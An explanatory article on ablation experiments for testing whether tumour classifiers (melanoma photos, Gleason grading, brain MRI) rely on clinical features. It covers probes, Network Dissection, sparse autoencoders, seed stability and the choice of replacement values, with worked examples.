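# Ablation as a test of whether a tumour classifier has learned the distinguishing features of each class

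## What the test is and what it is meant to show

A tumour classifier is a neural network that assigns a medical image, such as a photograph of a mole, a microscope slide or an MRI scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on images that doctors have already labelled, then report its accuracy, the share of new images it labels correctly. Accuracy does not show how the network reaches its answers. It may use the features that pathologists or radiologists use to tell the tumours apart, or something that merely correlates with the label in that collection of images, such as a ruler beside the suspicious moles. In ablation, an experimenter tests which it uses by removing part of the trained network or part of the image and measuring how the predictions for each class change.

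In *A Robust End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Approach for Effective and Reliable BTD*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 2,400 brain scans, half of them with a tumour, and tested it on 600 others. It labelled 596 of these correctly (99.33%). In the abstract, they credit the network's layers with computing "the most distinctive deep features". The score alone does not show this, because a network could have reached the same score from differences in grey level between machines if the scans with tumours had come from one machine and the normal scans from another.

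### Units, activations and class scores

A neural network of this kind is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of many units, also called neurons or channels. A unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight that training has fixed, adds them up and puts out a number of its own. That output, for a given image, is the unit's activation. The last layer turns activations into one score for each class:

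$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight from that unit to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Most classifiers then convert the scores $z_k$ into probabilities that sum to one, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$, and output the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a unit in the last layer before the class scores has an activation of 3 on a photograph and a weight of 2 towards melanoma. It adds 6 to the melanoma score, and setting it to zero removes that 6. If the unit has no weight towards the other classes, their scores don't change, but their probabilities rise because all the probabilities must still add up to one. Changing one class's score therefore changes the probabilities of the others too. The effect of removing a unit in an earlier layer is harder to calculate because its output passes through further layers, so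 the experimenter has to run the network again and measure it.

Single units are often hard to interpret. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that one neuron frequently encodes information about several concepts. Researchers therefore also work with directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many units, and may look for them with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. A learned feature is a unit or direction that responds to some pattern in the input. A clinical feature is a property of a tumour that experts use to tell classes apart. Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular learned feature matches a clinical one.

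### What experts use to tell the classes apart

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shapes that the glands form under the microscope. *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025) describes the shapes that belong to each grade. In Gleason pattern 3, the tumour forms separate, well-formed glands. In pattern 4, the glands are poorly formed, fused, glomeruloid (with a tuft of cells inside, like the filters of a kidney) or cribriform (a continuous sheet of tumour cells with several holes and no supporting tissue in between). Pattern 5 has few glands or none, and instead has single cells, cords, nests, solid fields or comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a tumour nest). The grouping is partly a convention. A consensus meeting in 2005 still counted some small cribriform glands as pattern 3, and a meeting in 2014 moved them to pattern 4. A network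 trained on labels from before 2014 could therefore follow its labels correctly and still misgrade small cribriform glands under the current rules.

The best-known list of signs for melanoma is the ABCD criteria: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation and a diameter above 6 mm. According to *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, the criteria spread in the mid-1980s, mainly in the United States. *Benign Nevi Mimicking Melanoma* dates the addition of E, for an evolving lesion, to 2004. A single photograph does not show change over time, so a classifier that receives only one cannot use E. *Head and Neck Melanoma* warns that nodular and unpigmented melanomas may lack the other signs.

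On brain MRI, gliomas, meningiomas and pituitary tumours can largely be told apart by their site and margin. A glioma grows within the brain tissue and usually infiltrates it, so its margin tends to be irregular and hard to trace. A meningioma grows from the membranes around the brain and presses on the brain from outside. It typically has a smooth margin and a broad base against the dura, the outermost membrane. A pituitary tumour lies in or just above the sella, the bony hollow at the base of the skull that holds the pituitary gland, and mostly has a clear outline.

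Some of these properties can be measured without a neural network. *XMorph* (Salem Ghahfarokhi, Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) treats an irregular outline as a hallmark of infiltrating growth. It takes 256 points along the tumour's outline, divides each point's distance $r_i$ from the tumour's centre by the mean distance $\bar r$, and measures irregularity as the standard deviation of the ratios $r_i/\bar r$. A circle scores zero, and the score rises as the outline departs from a circle. An experimenter can use a measure like this to check whether a learned feature follows the tumour's margin or something else in the image.

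### Removing part of a trained network

Ablation means removing a unit, a learned feature, or part of the input of a trained network and measuring the effect without retraining the network. In the simplest version, the experimenter sets a unit's activation to zero and runs the rest of the network unchanged.

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage a region of an animal's brain, or study patients with such damage, and observe which abilities suffer. They infer that the region is involved in producing those abilities. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation in neural networks as the same kind of intervention. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Allen Newell brought the term into the study of technical systems. Newell argued that engineers often do not know what each part of a complex system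 contributes, even when they designed all of it. Early work on neural networks used damage mainly to show that performance declines gradually as more of the network is removed, a general property called graceful degradation.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked which units matter for which classes. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then disabled the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. The intact network classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, but very unevenly. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by around 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the rest. Removing unit 19 lowered accuracy by only 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. Unit 12 matters more to overall accuracy,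 but unit 19 is the better candidate for a feature of one particular class, which only the class-by-class figures show. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%.

### The other experiment called an ablation study

Papers that present a new tumour classifier commonly include a section headed "ablation study", but it usually describes a different test from the one covered here. In that test, called an architecture ablation study, the developers retrain the model without one of its components to see what the component adds to accuracy. Hütten and colleagues observe that such studies often justify a design after the fact, and that they offer little insight into the internal structure of the finished model.

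A skin cancer system shows the difference. Sajid, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology-guided attention networks for explainable skin cancer detection under clinical uncertainty*, worked with HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes. Their system first outlines the lesion and blanks out the skin around it, a step called segmentation, and then classifies what remains. Four of the versions they compared are these:

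| Version of the system | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.12 | 99.18 |
| Without lesion segmentation | 98.31 | 98.10 |
| With standard attention | 97.86 | 97.69 |
| Without uncertainty estimation | 98.96 | 98.91 |

The drop from 99.12% to 98.31% amounts to about 81 images. Sajid and colleagues conclude that focusing on the lesion is very important for sensitivity, which is a reasonable reading as advice on how to build the system. But the drop doesn't show whether the network uses asymmetry or an irregular border. Without the segmentation step, the classifier receives the surrounding skin as well as the lesion, and the lesion keeps its shape, edge and all its colours, so the comparison removes no clinical feature.

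The accuracy figures also combine all the classes. Ordinary moles make up 6,705 of the images, and dermatofibromas, which are benign growths, make up only 115. A version of the system could misclassify half of the dermatofibromas and lose only about 0.6 points of accuracy, less than the difference the segmentation step makes.

The two kinds of experiment can disagree about the same component. Hütten and colleagues studied DETR, a network that locates and labels objects in photographs. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder then finds the objects. When DETR's designers built it without the encoder's layers, its accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, compared with 8.2 points when they took the output from the first decoder layer instead of the last. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected a trained DETR to be most sensitive to damage in the decoder. They then set half of the weights in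 one attention component at a time to zero. Damage to the encoder lowered the fit between predicted and true object outlines by 39 points, and damage to the most sensitive part of the decoder lowered it by 26. The two studies used different accuracy measures, so only the order of the components can be compared, and that order reversed. This is probably because retraining lets the remaining parts take over the missing work. An architecture ablation study therefore measures how well a network could perform without a component, whereas ablation of a trained network measures how much the existing network relies on it.

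### Present, relied on, internalised

The claim that a network "has learned what an irregular border is" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for a weak interpretation as evidence for a strong one.

On the weakest reading, a classifier has learned a feature if its activations contain information about that feature. Someone could then work out from the activations alone whether the border is irregular, for instance by training a simple second classifier on them. The network itself may still not use this information. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with the brain. They can decode what kind of object a person is viewing from regions that respond mainly to faces, but Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) note in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* that researchers still debate whether all this information plays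 a part in recognition.

Experiments on networks give good reason to distinguish the features a network contains from those it uses. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews work that compared how selectively a unit responds to one class with how much accuracy falls when the unit is removed. Selectivity had little relationship to the loss in overall accuracy and only a weak one to the largest loss in any single class, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for their class, but many others were unimportant. A unit that responds almost only to melanomas may therefore contribute little to a tumour classifier's accuracy.

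Reliance is the stronger claim that the network's prediction changes when the feature is removed and everything else stays the same. Ablation tests this claim directly. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) likewise describes ablation as a check on whether a component is necessary for the observed behaviour.

The strongest claim is that the network has internalised the feature, meaning that it represents the clinical feature itself and uses it for the right class even when the feature's usual accompaniments are absent. Suppose doctors tended to lay a ruler beside suspicious moles when photographing them. The ruler is then a confounder, something that goes with the class in the data without being a property of the tumour. A learned feature that responds to ruler markings would be active on most of the melanomas, and because many of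 these also have irregular borders, an experimenter could easily label it "irregular border". Removing it would lower the melanoma predictions, showing that the network relies on it, but the label would still be wrong. Before claiming that the network has internalised irregular borders, the experimenter needs to know that the learned feature follows the border in photographs without a ruler, and that the network still uses it there to recognise melanoma.

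The accompanying feature can also be another real sign of the tumour. Ragged edges and mixed colours often occur together in melanomas. In any collection where they always appear together, a learned feature that responds to the colours would look like one that responds to the edges.

### Predicting the effect of each removal

A claim about reliance becomes testable when someone writes down, before the experiment, what each removal should do. A convenient form is a table with a row for every feature and a column for every class. Each cell holds the predicted change in recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly. If $R_c$ is the recall for class $c$ in the intact network and $R_c^{-f}$ the recall after the removal of feature $f$, the effect is

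$$E(f,c) = R_c - R_c^{-f}$$

For the brain tumours the hypothesis that the network uses the radiologist's features gives this table:

| Feature removed | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrating margin | large fall | small | small |
| Broad base on the dura | small | large fall | small |
| Position in the sella | small | small | large fall |

The effects should be large on the diagonal, where the ablated feature is the one that distinguishes the class being tested, and small elsewhere. The experimenter has to set numerical thresholds for "large" and "small" in advance, say more than 30 points and less than 5, or almost any result will seem to match the prediction.

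Recall is a better measure here than a count of how often the network outputs each class. The network must still assign a class to a glioma it no longer recognises. If it labels the glioma as meningioma, the meningioma count rises even though the network classifies actual meningiomas as before.

Some hypotheses don't predict a simple diagonal. Cribriform glands are one of the four forms of Gleason pattern 4, and plenty of pattern 4 tissue contains none. Removing the learned features for cribriform glands should therefore have a large effect on images that contain them and almost none on other pattern 4 images. The prediction needs a separate column for each group, because a single pattern 4 column would average out the difference. A feature can also count as evidence against a class, so removing it should produce an off-diagonal rise in predictions of that class. In *Transferable Named Sparse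 Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) removed the learned features for well-formed glands, and the number of pattern 4 calls rose by 52%.

### Reading the results

Suppose someone runs the brain tumour experiment on a network with 95% recall for every class. The figures below are invented and give the fall in recall in percentage points.

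| Learned feature removed | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrating margin | 58 | 3 | 1 |
| Broad base on the dura | 4 | 46 | 2 |
| Position in the sella | 31 | 29 | 35 |

Removing the margin feature lowers glioma recall from 95% to 37%. The network therefore needs the feature for most of its correct glioma calls, but still gets the rest right without it. Necessity is a matter of degree in an experiment over many images, unlike in logic, where it is all or nothing.

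Conversely, a feature is sufficient for a class if it is enough, by itself, to produce that class. Removing the feature doesn't test this, so the experimenter has to keep it and remove the others, or insert it where it was missing. If inserting the margin feature's usual glioma activation into scans of meningiomas made the network call 10% of them glioma, the feature would be far from sufficient for a glioma call, though necessary for most of them. A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary. For a pathologist, a cribriform gland is enough to establish pattern 4 but is not required for it.

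Specificity is how much more a removal affects the feature's own class than the others. One way to measure it is to subtract the largest effect on any other class from the effect on the feature's own class, which gives 55 points for the margin, 42 for the base on the dura and 4 for the position in the sella. Removing the position in the sella led to a loss of 35 points on pituitary tumours, but also 31 on gliomas and 29 on meningiomas. The loss on pituitary tumours therefore doesn't clearly support the hypothesis. The removal may have damaged the network, or the learned feature may carry information that every class depends on, such as where the skull lies in the picture.

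If the experimenter had removed only the margin feature, one could object that gliomas suffered most because they are the hardest class, and that any damage would affect them first. Removing the dural feature answers this objection, because meningiomas then lose 46 points and gliomas only 4. Each removal harms one class and spares the other, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension. From the two results together, one infers that the areas are relatively independent. The sella feature does not form a double dissociation with either of the other features, because removing it harms every class.

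Prince and colleagues identified units in a neural network that responded selectively to faces, scenes, bodies or written words. They set one group at a time to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy for each of 1,000 object categories. The patterns of loss were almost unrelated across groups, with an average correlation of 0.02 between pairs of groups and −0.21 between faces and scenes. If the ablations had caused only general damage, these correlations would have been well above zero, because the same fragile categories would have lost accuracy each time.

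Researchers dispute how much a double dissociation proves. The classical inference assumes that the mind consists of modules, parts that work largely on their own, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* records extensive criticism of that assumption. The assumption is also doubtful for neural networks, because one unit often represents several concepts. The safer conclusion from the invented table is that recognising gliomas and recognising meningiomas depend to a considerable degree on different learned features. The row names may still be wrong. Gliomas often cause swelling in the surrounding tissue, and a learned feature that responded to the swelling could produce the same 58, 3 and 1 as one that responded to the margin.

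## Finding the units that carry a clinical feature

In the invented brain tumour experiment, a learned feature for the infiltrating margin had already been found. In practice, a layer may contain a thousand or more unlabelled units, so the experimenter has to work out which to remove. Four methods are common, and they differ mainly in what doctors have to supply: a diagnosis for each image, an outline of the feature, a yes or no on whether the feature is present, or an opinion on sample images after the search.

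### Ranking units by class

The simplest method needs only the diagnoses. The experimenter runs all the images through the network, records every unit's activation and compares the averages between classes. A common index of class selectivity is

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{j,c} - \mu_{j,\text{rest}}}{\mu_{j,c} + \mu_{j,\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{j,c}$ is the mean activation of unit $j$ on class $c$ and $\mu_{j,\text{rest}}$ its mean on all other images. A unit that averages 3 on melanomas and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The units with the highest scores become the candidates for removal.

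*Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting learned features in pathology networks, ranks those features by a related measure. For each feature, it sorts image tiles (small squares cut from a slide) by how active the feature is on them. It then calculates the share of tiles that belong to a given class in longer and longer stretches from the top of the list, and averages those shares. Two pathologists assessed the features on colorectal tissue without knowing how the tool had labelled them. They agreed that all 50 features labelled as responding to a single pattern did so. But they judged that 32 of the 38 features labelled as mixed also responded to a single pattern, mostly one that occurs in several diagnostic classes. Ranking by class can therefore mislabel a feature as mixed when several classes share the pattern it responds to.

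Comparing different diagnoses can also pick out units that respond to the wrong feature, such as the ruler beside suspicious moles. To find units that respond to an irregular border, it is better to use the same index to compare melanomas that have one with melanomas that don't. All the images then have the same diagnosis, so a unit can't score well just by responding to something else that melanomas have in common. Rulers remain a problem if doctors used them more often when the border looked irregular.

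### Comparing activation maps with an expert's outline

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, also uses the position of the feature in the image. It works on convolutional networks, in which each channel applies the same weights at every position and so produces a whole grid of activations, its activation map. The experimenter collects a channel's activations over all the images and sets a threshold $T$ that only a small share of them exceed. The next step is to enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation reaches $T$. These pixels form a mask $M$, which the experimenter compares with the expert's outline $G$ by intersection over union:

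$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

If the mask covers 300 pixels, the outline encloses 400, and they share 200, the union is 500 pixels and the IoU is 0.4. A channel counts as a detector for the feature if its IoU exceeds a cutoff chosen beforehand.

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, were early to apply the method to tumours. They trained three networks to outline gliomas and their parts on MRI scans. In one network, they found a channel whose mask covered the whole tumour and another whose mask covered the oedema, the swelling around it. The other two networks had similar detectors. These channels are not very surprising, since the training data contained outlines of the tumour and its parts. A third channel appeared to pick out the brain's grey and white matter. The training data had no outline of these to compare the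 channel with, so Natekar and colleagues identified it by eye.

Some of their choices make the overlaps look better than they would on new scans. They set the threshold at the top 1% of activations because this gave the best masks, both visually and in overlap with the known outlines. They also removed scattered specks from each mask and kept only its largest connected region inside the brain. The threshold also limits the IoU in any use of the method. If the mask covers 1% of all pixels in the collection and the feature covers 4%, the IoU over the whole collection can't exceed 0.25, even if every marked pixel is correct. A large structure may therefore score low because of the threshold.

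Expert outlines are expensive, so later work uses text instead. Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, labelled the neurons of mammography networks using a vision-language model, a pair of networks that turn images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. With two radiologists, they listed 763 concepts, 369 from mammography and 394 from elsewhere, such as colours and objects. The vision-language model scored how well each concept fits each mammogram. For each neuron, they took the images that activated it most, usually the top 100, and assigned it the concept that fits those images best, after correcting for concepts that fit the whole collection.

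The five best concepts for neuron 242 all contained the word "calcification", and the five images that activated it most all showed several calcifications, the bright specks that can be a sign of breast cancer. Neuron 451 seemed to respond to breast implants. Four of its five best concepts mentioned implants, and four of its five top images showed them. The images are weak evidence for this, because Salahuddin and colleagues tested the neuron on 42 mammograms with implants and 42 without. Five images drawn at random from such a set include at least four with implants about 18% of the time, so in a network with many neurons, some could match this result by chance.

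The method labels every neuron with the concept that fits best, even when none fits well. In these two examples, the network under study was also the image half of the vision-language model that supplied the labels. If that model confused a surgical clip with a calcification, the neuron's label would repeat the mistake. Salahuddin and colleagues also found that further training for a specific task changes what the neurons respond to. Their classifiers captured some groups of concepts, such as benign calcifications, better than the original network did, and others, such as breast density, worse. An experimenter ablating a classifier should therefore locate the feature in that classifier rather than in the network it was built from.

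### Probes and concept directions

A clinical feature may be spread over many units, so that no single one stands out. A linear probe looks for it in all of them together. It is a small second classifier that receives the activations $a$ of one layer and predicts whether the feature is present:

$$p(\text{irregular border}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot a + c)}}$$

The product $v \cdot a$ is a weighted sum of the activations. A dermatologist labels each photograph by whether the border is irregular, and training adjusts the weights $v$ and the constant $c$ to reproduce those labels. If the probe also predicts these labels correctly on new photographs, the layer contains information about the border. The weights also define a direction across the units, and the experimenter can remove that direction.

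A large weight on a unit doesn't necessarily mean that the unit responds to the clinical feature. Suppose one unit responds to both the irregular border and the brightness of the photograph, and a second unit responds to brightness alone. The best probe for the border subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the brightness and leaves the border. The second unit therefore receives a large weight even though it doesn't respond to borders. Removing the units with the largest weights would remove this brightness detector along with the unit that responds to the border.

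A simpler concept direction, the mean activation on images with the feature minus the mean on images without it, avoids this particular mistake. In the example, the second unit would drop out if the two groups of photographs were equally bright on average. Otherwise, the direction would also include brightness.

Vision-language models can supply such directions from text, without any marked images, but the directions for related phrases overlap. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) explained the output of slide classifiers using a bank of tissue descriptions. Explanations that could spread over the whole bank did no better than a random baseline at recovering known morphology, while sparse explanations, which use only a few concepts, recovered a substantial part of it. Overlap is a plausible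 reason, since it makes a classifier that depends on one concept seem to depend on many.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far begin with a feature that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with the network's activations and breaks them down into a large dictionary of learned features, which people name afterwards. *SCALE* (2026) gives a typical construction for pathology. A large network pre-trained on slides turns each tile into a list of 1,536 activations, $a$. The SAE's encoder converts these into 12,288 new numbers, $f$:

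$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a learned feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for feature $k$, and the feature contributes $f_k d_k$ to the activations on a given tile. To ablate the feature, the experimenter subtracts $f_k d_k$ from the activations and runs the rest of the network on the result.

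With eight times as many features as activations, there are endless ways to rebuild $a$, most of them useless for interpretation. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over a batch of $B$ tiles:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert a_i - \hat a_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert f_i \rVert_1$$

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations, so the loss is lower when the SAE describes each tile with few active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The hope is that a feature active on few tiles will respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a type of cell.

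The second part also lowers the strength of features that ought to be active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this in a small artificial network by keeping the SAE's choice of active features and recalculating only their strengths, which rose by 22.5% on average. An ablation that subtracts such a feature at its understated strength would leave part of it in place. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features on each input. When Bal tested one of these, recalculation hardly changed the average strength.

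*Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports individual features whose activation correlates strongly with the number of cells of a particular type, including plasma cells and lymphocytes, both of which are immune cells. These features did not appear in a network trained on everyday photographs, so they are unlikely to be general responses to colour or texture. They also carried over to a second dataset. However, the study concludes that sparse autoencoders do not yet produce features that each represent exactly one pattern. A correlation with cell counts also does not show whether a feature responds to plasma cells themselves or to the inflamed tissue where they tend to gather.

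### Why a location is only a hypothesis

All four methods produce a candidate unit or direction that appears to be associated with the clinical feature, but the candidate can be wrong in several ways.

A unit's top images may not show every pattern it responds to. The same can be true of a feature in an SAE, which is meant to separate such patterns. For each of 83 concepts, Bal found the feature with the closest direction in an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2. A handful of features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. In a tumour classifier, ablating such a feature would remove several things at once, and the experimenter would attribute the effect to whichever concept they had been looking for.

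The dictionary depends on the seed, a setting that determines the random numbers from which an SAE starts training. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds learn different features. Ablating a feature that appears in only one training run is therefore a poor basis for a claim about the classifier.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often an ablation survives a change of seed. The experiments used two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and everyday photographs rather than tumours. In each of three settings, which varied the network, the layer or the size of the dictionary, Li trained five SAEs and sampled 128 features from each. Every feature received a partner in each of the other four SAEs, chosen so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible overall. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then ablated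 the feature and its partner separately and compared the changes in the network's output:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change from ablating the first feature, $\delta'$ is the change from ablating its partner, and the sums are over the test images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. For example, a pair would just pass if $\delta'$ were half of $\delta$ on every image.

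| Setting | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass with all four partners, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (57%) |

The test is demanding enough to be informative. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. Similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs agreed well both in their directions and in the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active, but 208 of them failed. Few failures in the last setting seem to have occurred because the second SAE had divided the feature into several. When Li replaced the partner with a fitted combination of all the second SAE's features, the number of passes there rose only from 1,790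 to 1,852.

The three percentages vary so much between settings that they probably won't hold for a pathology network, but the test can be used there too. Before treating a learned feature as the classifier's own feature for cribriform glands, an experimenter can train a few more SAEs from other seeds, find the matching features and check that removing them changes the grades in the same way.

### Strong activation, little effect

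Barrett and colleagues described a weak link between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. A similar weak link appears in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied it in four language models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They ranked learned features by how closely their activity tracked the model's answers, then ablated them. After a sentence about what people speak in Turkey, one model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though removing the top-ranked one had altered the activations four times as much.

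Guo and colleagues explain the gap with a small example. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first unit predicts the output perfectly, but changing that unit does not affect the output. More images would not reveal that the first unit has no effect, because the two activations match on every image. To discover this, an experimenter has to intervene on the network or use its weights.

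The cheapest way to use the weights is the gradient, which gives the rate at which a class score changes when the activations change slightly. For feature $k$ with activation $f_k$ and direction $d_k$, the predicted effect of ablation on the score $z_c$ of class $c$ is

$$\Delta z_c \approx -f_k\,(d_k \cdot \nabla_a z_c)$$

For a unit in the last layer before the class scores, the formula is exact and gives minus the unit's activation times its weight. For earlier layers it is an approximation, because the rest of the network may respond differently to a large change than to a small one.

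In the language models, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. Linear probes were correct in 17–35% of cases, worse than a coin toss, partly because they often predicted zero, which counted as wrong. They read the activations only at the last word, while many of the features that mattered were active at earlier words. The same problem could arise in a tumour classifier if a probe read only a summary of the whole image and the feature was active in a few patches. Gradients are useful for shortening a list of candidates, but ablation is still needed to test them, because the gradient approximation failed for most features when Guo and colleagues pushed the activations far beyond their normal range.

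A candidate may also be inactive on images that contain the clinical feature. Bal built a network of 8 units that had to represent up to 32 artificial features, so the correct directions were known, and trained SAEs on it. The usual check on an SAE is the cosine between a known direction and the closest one in the dictionary. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, but the check usually ignores the sign, so opposite directions also count as a match. In the better of two SAEs, all 22 features that the network had represented had a match with a cosine above 0.90. Two of these matches, with cosines above 0.999, were never active when the feature was present, and ablating them had no effect.

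This happened because the network stored two of these features at opposite ends of a single direction, and the SAE learned one feature for that direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the SAE feature was active at only one end. The cosine was measured without its sign, so both ends counted as found.

A second, deliberately poor SAE had 17 such inactive matches among 22. Bal's abstract presents this as up to 77% of the features that pass the cosine test, but only one of the 17 had passed it. When Bal repeated the training under stricter control of random variation, 18 features passed and 3 of them had inactive matches. That 3 in 18 is the better guide to how often the usual check misleads, though it too comes from an artificial network. Before ablating a tumour classifier's learned feature for cribriform glands, the experimenter should count how often it is active on tiles that contain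 them. If it is never active on those tiles, an ablation without effect shows only that the search found the wrong feature.

### Choosing a method and dividing the images

The choice of method depends largely on what the doctors have marked or are willing to mark.

| What the experts can supply | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis for each image | Ranking by class selectivity | Also finds whatever else goes with the class |
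| An outline of the feature | Network Dissection | Score depends on the threshold |
| A yes or no for the feature in each image | Probe or concept direction | May find information the network doesn't use |
| A list of phrases, with a vision-language model for that kind of image | Text labels | Repeats the errors of that model |
| An opinion on sample images afterwards | Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary changes with the seed |

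The choice of method also depends on the clinical feature. Network Dissection is a natural choice for cribriform glands because a pathologist can outline them on the slide. Asymmetry is a property of the whole mole and can't be outlined, so a probe trained on a dermatologist's yes-or-no labels is more suitable. An experimenter could also combine methods, for example by searching an SAE's dictionary for the feature whose activation best matches the outlines of cribriform glands, then using gradients to check whether it is likely to affect the grade.

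Whatever the method, the feature needs to be tested on different images from those used to find it, because searching a large dictionary produces good matches by luck. Suppose an experimenter compares a pathologist's marks on 100 tiles with 12,288 learned features, none of which is related to the marks. The correlations will typically differ from zero by about 0.1 by chance, and if the features vary independently, the largest will be close to 0.4, which would look like a real, if moderate, match. On a new set of tiles, the same feature's correlation would be zero on average.

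The measured effect of an ablation has the same problem. If the experimenter tries many features and keeps the one whose removal lowers glioma recall most, part of that drop is due to the particular scans in the set. Guo and colleagues therefore chose their features on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects on 1,755 others. Li used separate photographs to train the SAEs, to predict which pairs would pass and to score them. Medical collections should be split by patient. Tiles from one slide share the same tumour, stain and scanner, so they are hardly new data for testing a feature that was found using other tiles from that slide.

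## Choosing what to put in place of a removed feature

The later layers of a network need a number from every unit, so an experimenter who removes a unit has to put some value in its place. Setting it to zero is the simplest choice, but there are several others. The same question comes up when an experimenter masks part of an image. Inside the network, these are the common replacements:

| Method | New activation |
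|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $a_j' = 0$ |
| Mean ablation | $a_j' = \bar a_j$, the average of unit $j$ over a reference set of images |
| Resampling | $a_j' = a_j(x')$, the unit's activation on another image $x'$, drawn at random |
| Projecting out a direction | $a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$, where $v$ has length 1 |
| Removing an SAE feature | $a' = a - f_k d_k$ |

The first three methods replace the activation of a single unit, while projection works on all the units of a layer together. It subtracts the activations' component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

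### The same removal with opposite results

Suppose a network computes the score $z = 2a - 5$ from the activation $a$ of a single unit and classifies a tumour as positive if the score is above 0. The activation is 4 on tumours with a certain clinical feature and 2 on tumours without it. The two groups are the same size, so the mean activation is 3. Only the tumours with the feature are actually positive. The intact network gives them a score of 3 and the others a score of −1, so it classifies every tumour correctly.

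| Value put in place of $a$ | Score | Recall, with feature | Recall, without feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 or −1 | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | −5 | 0% | 100% |
| Mean | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Drawn from another tumour | 3 or −1 at random | 50% | 50% |

The network classifies every tumour as negative when the unit is zero-ablated and as positive when it is mean-ablated. An experimenter who used only zero ablation would report that the unit is needed to recognise positive tumours, while one who used only mean ablation would report that it is needed to recognise negative ones.

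Both replacements remove the same information, so they have the same effect on the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It falls from 1 in the intact network to 0.5, which is chance, after any of the three replacements, because the score no longer depends on the tumour. The recall figures differ only because the score changes sign at an activation of 2.5, which is above zero but below the mean.

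The mean also depends on the reference set. If only a fifth of the tumours had the feature, the mean would be 2.4 and the score −0.2, so mean ablation would make every call negative, as zero ablation does. An experimenter has to report which images were averaged.

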